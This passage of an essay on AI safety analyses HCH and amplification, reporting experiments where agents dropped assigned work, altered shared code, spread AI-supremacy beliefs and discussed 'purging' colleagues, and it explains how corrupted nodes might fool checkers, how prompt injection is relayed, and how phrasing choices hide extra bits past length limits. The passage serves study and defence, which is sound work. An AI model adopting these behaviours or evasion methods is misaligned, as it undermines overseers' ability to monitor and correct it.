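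More recent work has largely solved this for tasks with a known procedure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that gives each model call a single step, corrects errors at every step and discards answers whose form suggests a mistake. The system was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, a model that averaged one mistake per 100,000 moves would finish without an error only about 0.003% of the time.

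This is close to low-bandwidth work. The 20 discs have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) permitted arrangements, so describing one takes about 32 bits, slightly more than the 27 that Christiano considers fairly safe. But unlike research questions, the puzzle has a simple recipe that solves it every time.

The difference between tasks with and without a recipe also appears in *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026). Its method takes out the parts of a task that follow fixed rules, handles them in a way that guarantees the right result, and leaves the model only the rest. Nine models, ranging from one small enough to run locally to a frontier model, scored identically on the sub-tasks that could be split up this way. On the one sub-task that could not, scores still depended on the strength of the model. This fits Saunders's test, since the worker's own ability matters a great deal until people have worked out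 the procedure and hardly matters after that.

Other systems let a model decide how to divide a task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave models tools to search a long text, split it up and call themselves on the pieces. The models could handle texts more than ten times as long as they could normally read. Across four kinds of task, the method improved GPT-5's results by a median of 26% compared with repeatedly condensing the text, and by 13% compared with the coding agent Claude Code, at a similar cost.

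It isn't clear that the recursive calls caused the improvement. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) compared versions with and without them. The calls helped Qwen3-Coder, but GPT-5 did better without them in most cases. The paper suggests that splitting a text may be unnecessary or even disruptive for a model that already reads long texts well. If the same is true of people, a capable exemplar would lose more than a weak one from a tight limit.

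The system in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) is the closest match to HCH's structure. Its model can call a fresh copy of itself on a sub-task, and the copy returns only its final answer and discards its reasoning. Neither this system nor Zhang and colleagues' is low-bandwidth in Saunders's sense, because each copy can still read a large amount of text. Their successes support splitting tasks up, but not necessarily into pieces of four or five words.

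### Safe steps that lead to an unsafe result

Even if a tree could do all its work in tiny pieces, the combined result might be dangerous. In Christiano's example, mentioned earlier, one node asks for a description of the user's values and another asks which action is best by that description. A conscientious assistant might ask either question, and neither would corrupt the person who reads it.

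In the transit example, the description might mention cost, speed and comfort but leave out the night buses that hospital staff rely on. The best plan by that description could scrap every night bus to save money. The more plans the tree compares, the more likely it is to find one that fully exploits the omission. If officials object, the tree may have no reason to change the plan, because their objection isn't in the description either. It might even prefer a plan that is hard to cancel. A corrigible tree would treat the description as a guess and help officials correct it.

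The problem comes from using the answer to the first question as a fixed target for the second. Good sense doesn't reliably prevent this, since both questions are sensible. Christiano thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might avoid the problem today, but he expects it to go well mainly because he thinks researchers will learn more about which kinds of optimization make a system resist correction.

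A tight reading limit makes such mistakes harder to spot. The second node might see only "Which of [A], [B] and [C] best fits [D]?", with all the details behind pointers. From those words alone, it couldn't tell whether it was choosing a colour for the bus seats or something else.

### People writing down how to reason

Developers would therefore have to solve several hard problems before training a low-bandwidth system. They would need to know how to split tasks without losing too much ability, and a clearer definition of corrigibility to tell whether a way of splitting them is safe. Saunders adds that they would need to understand how people make progress in philosophy well enough to write it down as a procedure. To find a good theory of rational choice, for example, the procedure might have to specify what makes such a theory good, which theories to consider, and how plausible each is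 at the outset.

High-bandwidth overseers could deal with more of this as it came up. A node facing a difficult decision could read a summary of the considerations and use its judgment, without an explicit theory of how to decide.

Saunders concludes that in a low-bandwidth system, people work out how to reason explicitly, and the system learns from that instead of imitating ordinary human thinking. This gives up much of what made the original idea attractive, because imitating ordinary thinking would bring human common sense with it. He warns against combining the intuitive appeal of the high-bandwidth version with Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth one. Thinking through the difference made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach, but he was somewhat optimistic that further work would either make it look more likely to succeed or show why it won't.

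Christiano's view is less definite. He looks for a "core" of simple questions whose answers, used often enough, could support reasoning of any sophistication. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that people will explicitly understand the core and a 50% chance that it will be messy and learned from humans. An explicit core would be harder to find but easier to analyse and verify.

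It is also hard to decide when a limited tree is good enough. A limited person can't use knowledge that depends on seeing a lot at once, so the tree will miss some dangers that the same person would notice without the limit. A commenter told Christiano that it seems sensible not to trust a judgment made with less knowledge than you have. Christiano replied that you should be fairly happy to learn that you would expect an AI to be safe if you didn't know much chemistry, even though a chemist might foresee a disaster.

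Language models still seem to need people's help with dividing up tasks. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) describes DOLORES, a system that avoided some of the errors other systems made by splitting tasks into smaller pieces. Its instructions included worked examples of splitting. The researchers tested it with these examples removed, and also with general principles in their place. They concluded that the examples made the good performance possible, and that the models seemed to be matching patterns. A low-bandwidth tree would need good examples for kinds of research that nobody has yet done this way.

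### Computing costs and the comparison with bureaucracies

If each node reads less, the tree needs more nodes. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read a 100,000-word book in 27 sittings of fifteen minutes. At four words per node, 25,000 nodes would have to read it, and others would have to combine what they found. Each table look-up takes very little computation, so this wouldn't matter much for one book, but the number of look-ups multiplies when nodes combine phrases in many different ways or compare many books.

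Current systems have similar drawbacks. DOLORES uses a lot of text to achieve its extra accuracy, though its designers think cheaper models could do some of the work. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the experiments on recursive language models with two other models. It found that too much recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and a huge increase in the text the models had to process.

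Distillation can make the finished model cheaper to use, but developers still have to pay for the training data. Udell worries about this cost because a rival that skips the precautions may build a powerful system sooner. If safety depends on careful developers staying ahead, an expensive precaution could make the world less safe even if it works. He expects HCH with his precautions to perform much worse than competing systems, so other developers would have little reason to adopt it.

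More computing power may not help if people are bad at dividing up problems. One critic calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to fail for the same reasons as real ones. Supporters reply that people in real organisations have conflicting interests, while all the nodes in HCH have the same goal. The critic answers that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that bureaucracies fail mainly because it is hard to divide problems well and to judge work in a field you don't know.

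A commenter who had worked on many engineering teams had seen the same difficulty. Ten people could design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understood much of the project. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which someone who knew only lasers would never suggest. The commenter thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

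Another commenter pointed out that standard economic explanations of why organisations are inefficient depend on people having different interests. The critic replied that startups of about 20 people, who mostly shared a goal, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Ought's experiment partly supports the critic, since its judges had no obvious reason to mislead anyone but still made mistakes because they lacked context.

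HCH has some advantages over a real organisation. Its developers could spend years refining one good way of working and then use it at every node, whereas a company has to train each new employee. A defender also suggested that HCH could spend more than 99% of its time on checking, with teams trying different approaches and criticising each other. The critic doubted that this would be enough, because nobody can tell that a tree has overlooked an important question unless they already know the question. Markets and production lines show that some problems divide very well. But HCH could solve the remaining problems of AI safety only if nearly all of them divided well, and a tight limit on reading would make them harder to divide.

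### Nodes that inspect other nodes

Udell also considers having extra nodes read the other nodes' working notes and messages and look for evidence that one of them has turned against the task. If a node seemed corrupt, the system would remove it before its parent read the reply. Ordinary nodes could still read whole sentences and reports, so they would keep their skill at translation. A checker might also catch a one-bit lie, which no limit on communication can prevent. If a node writes in its notes that the second design costs more but replies the opposite, the checker can see both.

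As Udell understands it, Christiano is optimistic because people design defences deliberately, while harmful inputs arise as a by-product of other work. The defence should therefore make better use of the available computing power and keep its advantage as the tree grows. This is plausible when a node stumbles on a bad argument in a library book, but less convincing once a node is corrupt or an outsider has planned an attack, because the harm is then deliberate too. If a corrupted node knows that a copy of itself will read its notes, it can tailor them to that copy.

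The most obvious objection is that the checker may have to read the text that corrupted the first node. In the earlier example, about 67% of questions had a corrupted node in their tree. If checkers caught 90% of these nodes, only about 11% of questions would still have one. But if half of all harmful texts would corrupt every copy, including the checker, and checkers caught 90% of the other corrupted nodes, the figure would be about 46%. Knowing what to look for and seeing the text's effect on another node might help the checker, but probably not if a glance at the text is enough to corrupt a reader.

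Developers could limit the harm a corrupted checker can do by letting it send only one of two messages, "keep" or "remove". They could also have several checkers read the notes in small pieces, but that brings back the loss of context.

False alarms would also be a problem. If checkers wrongly flagged one honest node in a thousand, they would remove about 1,100 honest nodes per question, compared with roughly one corrupted node. Parents would have to work without those answers, or the system would have to ask fresh copies.

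Udell estimates that checking would roughly double the work for each question. In the example tree, that would mean about 556,000 hours instead of 278,000. But this assumes that each checker works alone. If checkers needed as much help as the nodes they inspect, every node could have twenty branches below it instead of ten. A tree with six levels would then have about 67 million nodes, roughly 60 times as many as before.

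Checking one node at a time would also miss dangers that come from combining safe steps. For example, one node's description of the user's values could become another node's target, and no single set of notes would show this. Ought describes a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, so that nodes can ask questions about the entire computation. This would make the combination visible in principle. But if each node still sees only a small part, understanding a huge tree is itself a hard problem that HCH has to split up. Ought therefore suspects a bootstrapping problem, where the tree might already need to be good at such reasoning before it could use inspection to improve itself.

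Saunders suggested to Udell that debate could screen questions before any node reads them. Two AI systems would argue in front of a human judge about whether a question was too manipulative for a node to read. Ideally, the judge would hear about any dangerous text without reading it, and the honest side would win because it could expose the other side's mistakes.

A commenter on Udell's post objected that a debater wins by convincing the judge in any way that works, so manipulating the judge may be a winning move. The screening was supposed to prevent such manipulation. The persuasion experiments described earlier make the worry more concrete, since people in them could hardly tell when an AI was saying something false. An honest opponent might help by pointing out the falsehoods, but it might have to quote the dangerous text to prove its case. Whether a text is manipulative also often depends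 on the whole text, so there may be no single passage that settles the debate, the way a single pixel can settle a debate about a picture.

Debaters can also make flawed arguments so long and complicated that neither side can find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Christiano considers it a large part of why debate and IDA probably won't keep working indefinitely without major new ideas. He sees little sign so far that it will be a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people.

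He made that comment in a later discussion of a related plan by Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time. Leike wanted people to use AI assistants to evaluate the work of other AI systems. Christiano said the safety of this plan relies on "some claims about offense-defense between teams of weak agents and strong ...", rather than on HCH giving good answers. Leike took the question to be whether a smart system could sneak something harmful, such as malicious code, past a motivated person with a similarly smart assistant.

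Christiano's remark was about Leike's plan rather than HCH, but checking nodes depend on a similar balance between attackers and defenders. Individual checkers can be corruptible if a team of them can usually expose what a corrupted node is doing. Nobody in the discussion showed that the defenders would win, and one participant asked whether AI companies should have to show this before relying on it.

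## What experiments with networks of AI agents show

Researchers can't corrupt a tree of human copies to see what happens, but they can try something similar with AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools, for example to write files or run programs. Agents built on the same model resemble the nodes of HCH because they start with the same knowledge and habits and influence each other mainly through text.

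These networks only partly resemble HCH. The agents often share files, keep notes between sessions and talk at length, whereas an HCH node reads a question and some replies, gives its answer and stops. The agents are seldom arranged in a strict tree, as HCH nodes are. They are also models rather than people, and a message that diverts a language model from its work may have no effect on a careful person. The experiments are better evidence about how corruption spreads through a network than about how often it would start in HCH.

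### Messages that agents pass on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas and goals that lead the agents who adopt them to spread them. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth had instructions to hold and spread a certain belief, and could do nothing except message the others.

The researchers used an evolutionary search to find effective instructions. A language model wrote variations, the researchers measured how well each one spread, and the next round started from the best ones. Two of the causes were fairly harmless (the welfare of whales and of AI systems) and two were harmful (the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans).

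Each agent had its own memory file. Near the end, the system warned the agents that it was about to wipe everything else and gave them one last chance to write down what mattered to them. A separate model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear advocacy of the belief, counted as infection. This strict test misses agents that adopt a belief without writing it down.

The harmless causes spread among agents built on nearly all the models. AI supremacy spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one run, Gemini agents dropped their assigned work, altered the shared code and left files to sustain the belief. Agents also discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined, even when both agents in the discussion had started with ordinary instructions.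 More dangerous steps were rare. An agent sent commands to its cloud hosting service in only one of 20 trials.

In another version, the sixth agent could write to just one colleague, who could write to the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the belief, because it usually got no further than that colleague. This version is the most like HCH, where corruption has to pass from each node to its parent. But the search had selected messages for how well they spread by direct contact, so messages selected for how well they spread by relay might reach more agents.

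The second experiment did select for relaying. Two agents at a time exchanged messages for ten turns each, and the system then wiped the conversation. Each infected agent then met new ones, with its files as the only record of what it had adopted. One of these was an identity file, whose text becomes part of the agent's standing instructions whenever it wakes up. The researchers tested the same beliefs again, along with messages that asked for one of four actions, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advert to deleting a user's files.

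Messages for all four actions spread through both main test models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later agents infected 55% if the message was in their identity file, but only 17% if it was in another file, mainly because they woke up and never mentioned it. About 88% of infected agents had the message in their identity file, so the average for later agents was around 50%. At that rate, six conversions in a row would succeed about 1.6% of the time, the same as in the middle row of the earlier table.

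That match is a coincidence, and the figure for HCH could be higher or lower. A node has no identity file for an attacker to rewrite, but it reads its helpers' replies and writes its own in a single sitting, so it has no chance to forget the message before passing it on.

Resistance varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the message was already in its own identity file, and it warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4, which had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as susceptible to the requested actions as Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to one message is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another, which is a problem for certifying an exemplar by testing.

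Some beliefs survived ten steps, but many changed on the way. A message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general promise that each mind would treat the next as real. One about America's importance turned into a note about the type of computer the agents ran on. These messages spread just as well after losing their original content. This is close to what Steiner predicted, since each copy of the model restated the message in its own words and pulled it towards something that other copies readily accept. The messages that kept their content mostly did so because agents copied them word for word.

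When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of 20 steps, copying errors and small edits produced some messages that were more infectious than the originals. This is a small example of the selection among patterns that worried Christiano.

The most effective defence was a short paragraph, which the researchers wrote in one attempt. It warned agents that some patterns of thought try to spread themselves, and that a request to do something and pass it on was a sign of one. When agents had this warning in their identity files, the requested actions did not spread at all, and some agents persuaded the infected agent to delete the message. The researchers then ran the search again with warned agents as the targets. After 15 rounds and more than 150 candidate messages, none had got past the first agent.

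This supports Udell's view that a forewarned exemplar would be much harder to corrupt. The warning probably works so well because all these messages had to include an open request to be passed on. A corrupted node needs no such request, because it can slant its answer about construction costs, or give its parent a reason to sabotage the project and leave the parent to work out what to tell others. Papadopoulos and colleagues also acknowledge that a more sophisticated message might get around the warning.

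Agents also spread the messages less when they had a task, as every HCH node does, often because they got absorbed in the task and forgot. Agents were also warier of messages that came through a social network. On a simulated network with other posts to read, the researchers never found a text message that infected a second generation of agents. They also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to get agents to pass a message from one to the next, but no clear case where this happened.

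Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They looked at how spread depends on the model, its instructions, the harmfulness of the content and the shape of the network, but not at the effect of limiting message length. A tight limit would presumably have stopped the messages that relied on word-for-word copying, since these were whole pages of text. The drifting messages are more of a concern because they kept spreading without any fixed wording.

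### How the shape of a network affects errors

Other researchers have studied how ordinary false claims spread, using the reproduction number from the study of infectious disease. Here, it is the average number of agents that one agent passes a false claim to. A claim spreads if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. At 2, for example, one mistaken agent leads to two more, then four, then eight.

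In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents built on three different models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, reading their neighbours' previous answers each time. The table gives the results when an attacker added false claims. "Growth" is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first. The defence checks claims against outside evidence, gives unreliable agents less weight and cuts off the worst ones.

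| Network | False claims | Growth | Reproduction number | Reproduction number with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 12.6% | 1.37 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Scale-free (a few agents have most of the links) | 13.9% | 1.45 | 1.21 | 0.92 |

These reproduction numbers are estimates from a formula, not counts of agents who changed their answers. If Pᵢⱼ is the modelled probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j, and there are N agents, then

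R = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

The formula adds the probabilities for all the links and divides by the number of agents. For the ring it gives 0.86, which should mean that false claims die out, yet their rate rose by 18%. Agents may have been making new mistakes, or the modelled probabilities may be too low. The ranking of the networks is more believable than the exact values. Six agents are also very few for judging how a scale-free network behaves.

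In HCH, the reproduction number depends on whether corruption is moving up or down the tree. If a corrupted node converts each node it writes to with probability s, the reproduction number going up is s, which can't exceed 1, because each node has only one parent. For a node with ten helpers, the reproduction number going down is 10s. At the 50% rate from the agent chains, corruption would multiply fivefold at each level going down and halve at each level going up. The root is still at risk because so many nodes lie below it.

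Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed a single error through six popular systems for organising agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions, then recorded which agents relied on it. In five of the six systems, every agent came to rely on it, even where some agents had the job of reviewing the others' work.

They also fitted a simple model to the results. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the false claim in round t. Then

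sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − β sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages i reads. β is the probability that one colleague who holds the claim passes it on in a given round, and δ is the probability that an agent who holds it drops it. With β = 0.37, the fitted value for networks where agents broadcast to each other, one mistaken colleague persuades an agent 37% of the time, but three of them do so 1 − 0.63³ = 75% of the time. Repetition makes the claim look like a consensus.

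For chains, the fitted β was 0.92. A claim passed on with that probability at each step survives six steps 61% of the time. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. This isn't surprising, because the notice was in the first agent's own instructions and the agent had no reason to doubt it. We therefore learn little about conversion from this experiment, but a lot about honest nodes that build on a false answer from below, which no limit on message length would prevent.

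In two systems where a manager hands out work to others, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, while an error that began with a worker had an infection rate of 15.9% in one system and 9.7% in the other. Nodes at the bottom of an HCH tree are in the worker's position, and nodes near the root are more like managers. When the researchers intervened at step 2, the error had affected one round of work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6, which is a reason to check a node's answer before its parent uses it. Xie and colleagues built a checker that does this by splitting each message into separate claims, and it kept the final result free of the error in at least 89% of runs.

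If links spread errors, removing some of them should help, but agents also use links to catch each other's mistakes. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when both aims are possible. In their example there are 32 agents, each of which is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote among itself and its k neighbours. For the majority to be right 90% of the time, k has to be at least 16. The reproduction number is

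R = q × τ × k,

where q is the probability that an agent adopts a false claim it receives, and τ measures how much each link exposes it to such claims. They set τ to 0.12. If q is 1/3, R stays below 1 as long as k is less than 25, so anything from 16 to 24 neighbours satisfies both requirements. If q is 2/3, R is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours, and no network of this kind is both accurate and safe.

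The calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Copies of one person don't, so a node in HCH would gain less accuracy from each extra opinion while still being exposed to its errors. The range that works could be much narrower, or might not exist.

Niu and colleagues also ran six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three networks, after giving one copy a false claim. That copy convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when it had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five, which is one third each time. The researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbours' reports were, and the model always went with the more reliable one. The test therefore confirms that an agent with more neighbours can mislead more of them, but it doesn't measure how easily the model is misled.

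### Fewer links and shorter messages

Giving every node in HCH fewer helpers would reduce the number of links, while a bandwidth limit leaves the tree as it is and shortens the messages. Another result from Niu and colleagues shows why these two measures aren't interchangeable. If each agent divides a fixed total amount of communication, b, among its neighbours, the reproduction number is q × b. Doubling the number of neighbours halves what each of them receives, and the two effects cancel. A sparse network is safer in this respect only if its agents also communicate less in total.

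One could treat a bandwidth limit as a reduction in τ, the exposure per link. Halving τ would then halve the reproduction number. But Udell hopes for a stronger effect, where messages below a certain size can't corrupt anyone at all. The model has no such threshold, and none of the studies of network shape varied message length, so they aren't evidence for or against one.

The best evidence on message length comes from research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. One reads the untrusted text but can't take any important action. It can send only short hints about what to do next to the other agent, which can act but never sees the text. Most tests limited hints to 100 characters, but those on AgentDojo, a collection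 of office, travel and banking tasks, allowed 200.

| Test and model | What the acting agent receives | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | The full text | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |
| | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The full text | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | Hints of up to 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |
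| | A plan made before reading the text | 30.9% | 0% |

The short hints stopped nearly all the attacks while barely reducing average performance, although running two agents was about twice as expensive. The success rate fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks that used the messaging service Slack, but rose on the other kinds of AgentDojo task. On another 60 tasks, in business and finance, successful attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 10% to 3.3% and its performance stayed at 95%.

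The cap alone didn't produce the security gains. A detector also screened every hint for suspicious content, and in the software tests a reminder told the acting agent not to treat hints as commands. Each improved security when the researchers tested it separately. But they also varied the cap from 50 to 200 characters and tried removing it. Longer hints helped the agent complete more of the 20 tasks used for this comparison, but also made successful attacks more common. So length does seem to matter, as Udell supposed.

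A limit of 100 characters is also generous. At the one bit per character assumed earlier, it allows about 100 bits, the size at which Christiano expects attacks on a person to exist. The researchers ran 20 searches for such attacks, and in each one a model wrote and revised a hint 100 times. None of the 20 resulting hints made the acting agent take the harmful action in its next step. That is encouraging, but 2,000 attempts are very few compared with the roughly 10³⁰ possible messages of that size.

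The result was worse over a whole task. When the researchers took complete control of the reading agent and chose the hints it passed on, the acting agent eventually carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7%). It didn't carry out the action again when they repeated those 11 tasks five times each, which suggests that chance played a large part. But the cap applies to each hint, and an agent may receive many during a task, so the test doesn't rule out that an argument split across several hints could work.

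Two features of the design would be hard to reproduce in HCH. First, the acting agent can check a hint against the program code, and it usually did so and found real bugs, whereas a node estimating the cost of a tunnel often has only the reply. Second, the reading agent sees everything the acting agent has done, so it only has to send what is missing, while an HCH helper sees only its question. Developers could copy the second feature by allowing long messages down the tree but only short ones up, so that helpers understood the context and could answer briefly. Corruption could then spread down easily, but only short messages could carry it back up.

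Stricter systems, like the one in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), let the acting agent receive only values of a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Such a value has hardly any room for an instruction, so the protection should be stronger than with free text. Hu and colleagues say these systems often perform much worse, because somebody has to decide in advance which questions the agent will need answered. Saunders saw the same difficulty for low-bandwidth overseers, who can work only with steps that people have already spelled out.

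Other systems pass values that the acting agent can't read, like the unopened pointers in meta-execution, or make the agent commit to a plan before anyone reads the untrusted text. CaMeL, the planning system in the table, stopped every attack when tested on AgentDojo but completed only half as many tasks as an agent with no defence. This may be partly because Hu and colleagues cut its attempts from ten to three to save computing time, but its designers had reported that it completed only about 35% of tasks even with all ten.

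The loss is greatest when the agent has to change its approach in response to what it reads, as in fixing a bug or doing research. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommends building agents that can do less. That trade is reasonable for an agent that books flights, but less so for HCH, which is supposed to answer questions that nobody knows how to approach.

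### Signals hidden in ordinary text

All these defences assume that a message's harm lies in what it says. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave one language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists also became fonder of owls. Filtering out mentions of the trait didn't prevent this.

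The effect largely disappeared when the two models had started from different weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model's weights affect everything it does, so a preference for owls also slightly changes how it writes lists of numbers. Training a second model with the same starting weights on those lists adjusts its weights in similar ways, so it picks up the preference too. If the second model started from different weights, the same lists lead to different adjustments.

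In *Thought Virus* (2026), Weckbecker and colleagues looked for a similar effect between agents that talk to each other without further training. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents' preferences among animals shifted after harmless-looking discussions that contained specially selected text, and neither side needed to notice. Identical copies may be especially susceptible because they share the same odd associations. An unrelated word that makes one copy slightly more inclined towards owls will probably do the same to the others.

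A liking for owls is far less serious than sabotage, and nobody has shown that people can influence each other this way. But HCH consists of copies of one person, who would share any odd associations that person has, and the copies in IDA are language models. A checker built on the same model might also respond to the signal without detecting a problem.

A cap on length only partly solves the problem. Suppose a node can phrase "about a third more" in eight equally natural ways. Its choice of phrase can then carry three extra bits without changing the answer or making it noticeably longer. Ten such replies can carry 30 extra bits to the parent, more than the 27 that Christiano considers fairly safe for everything a node reads. Saunders's limit includes these bits because it counts possible messages, but a word or character limit doesn't count them.

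Fixed formats work better here. If a node has to choose from a list of prices, each written in only one way, it can't vary the phrasing. It could still send a signal through its answer, for example by choosing between two equally reasonable prices, but a wrong choice might show up when other copies answer the same question. Having an unrelated model rewrite every reply might also remove much of the signal, though it could introduce errors.

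The limit protects IDA even less during training. A node may read only 27 bits, but developers train the next model on a large collection of answers. A hundred thousand 27-bit answers contain 2.7 million bits, and each answer could pass inspection. If developers start each new model from the same weights as the last, they also create the conditions in which Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits spread. Starting from different weights each time should make this less likely, but developers would have to repeat much of the earlier training.
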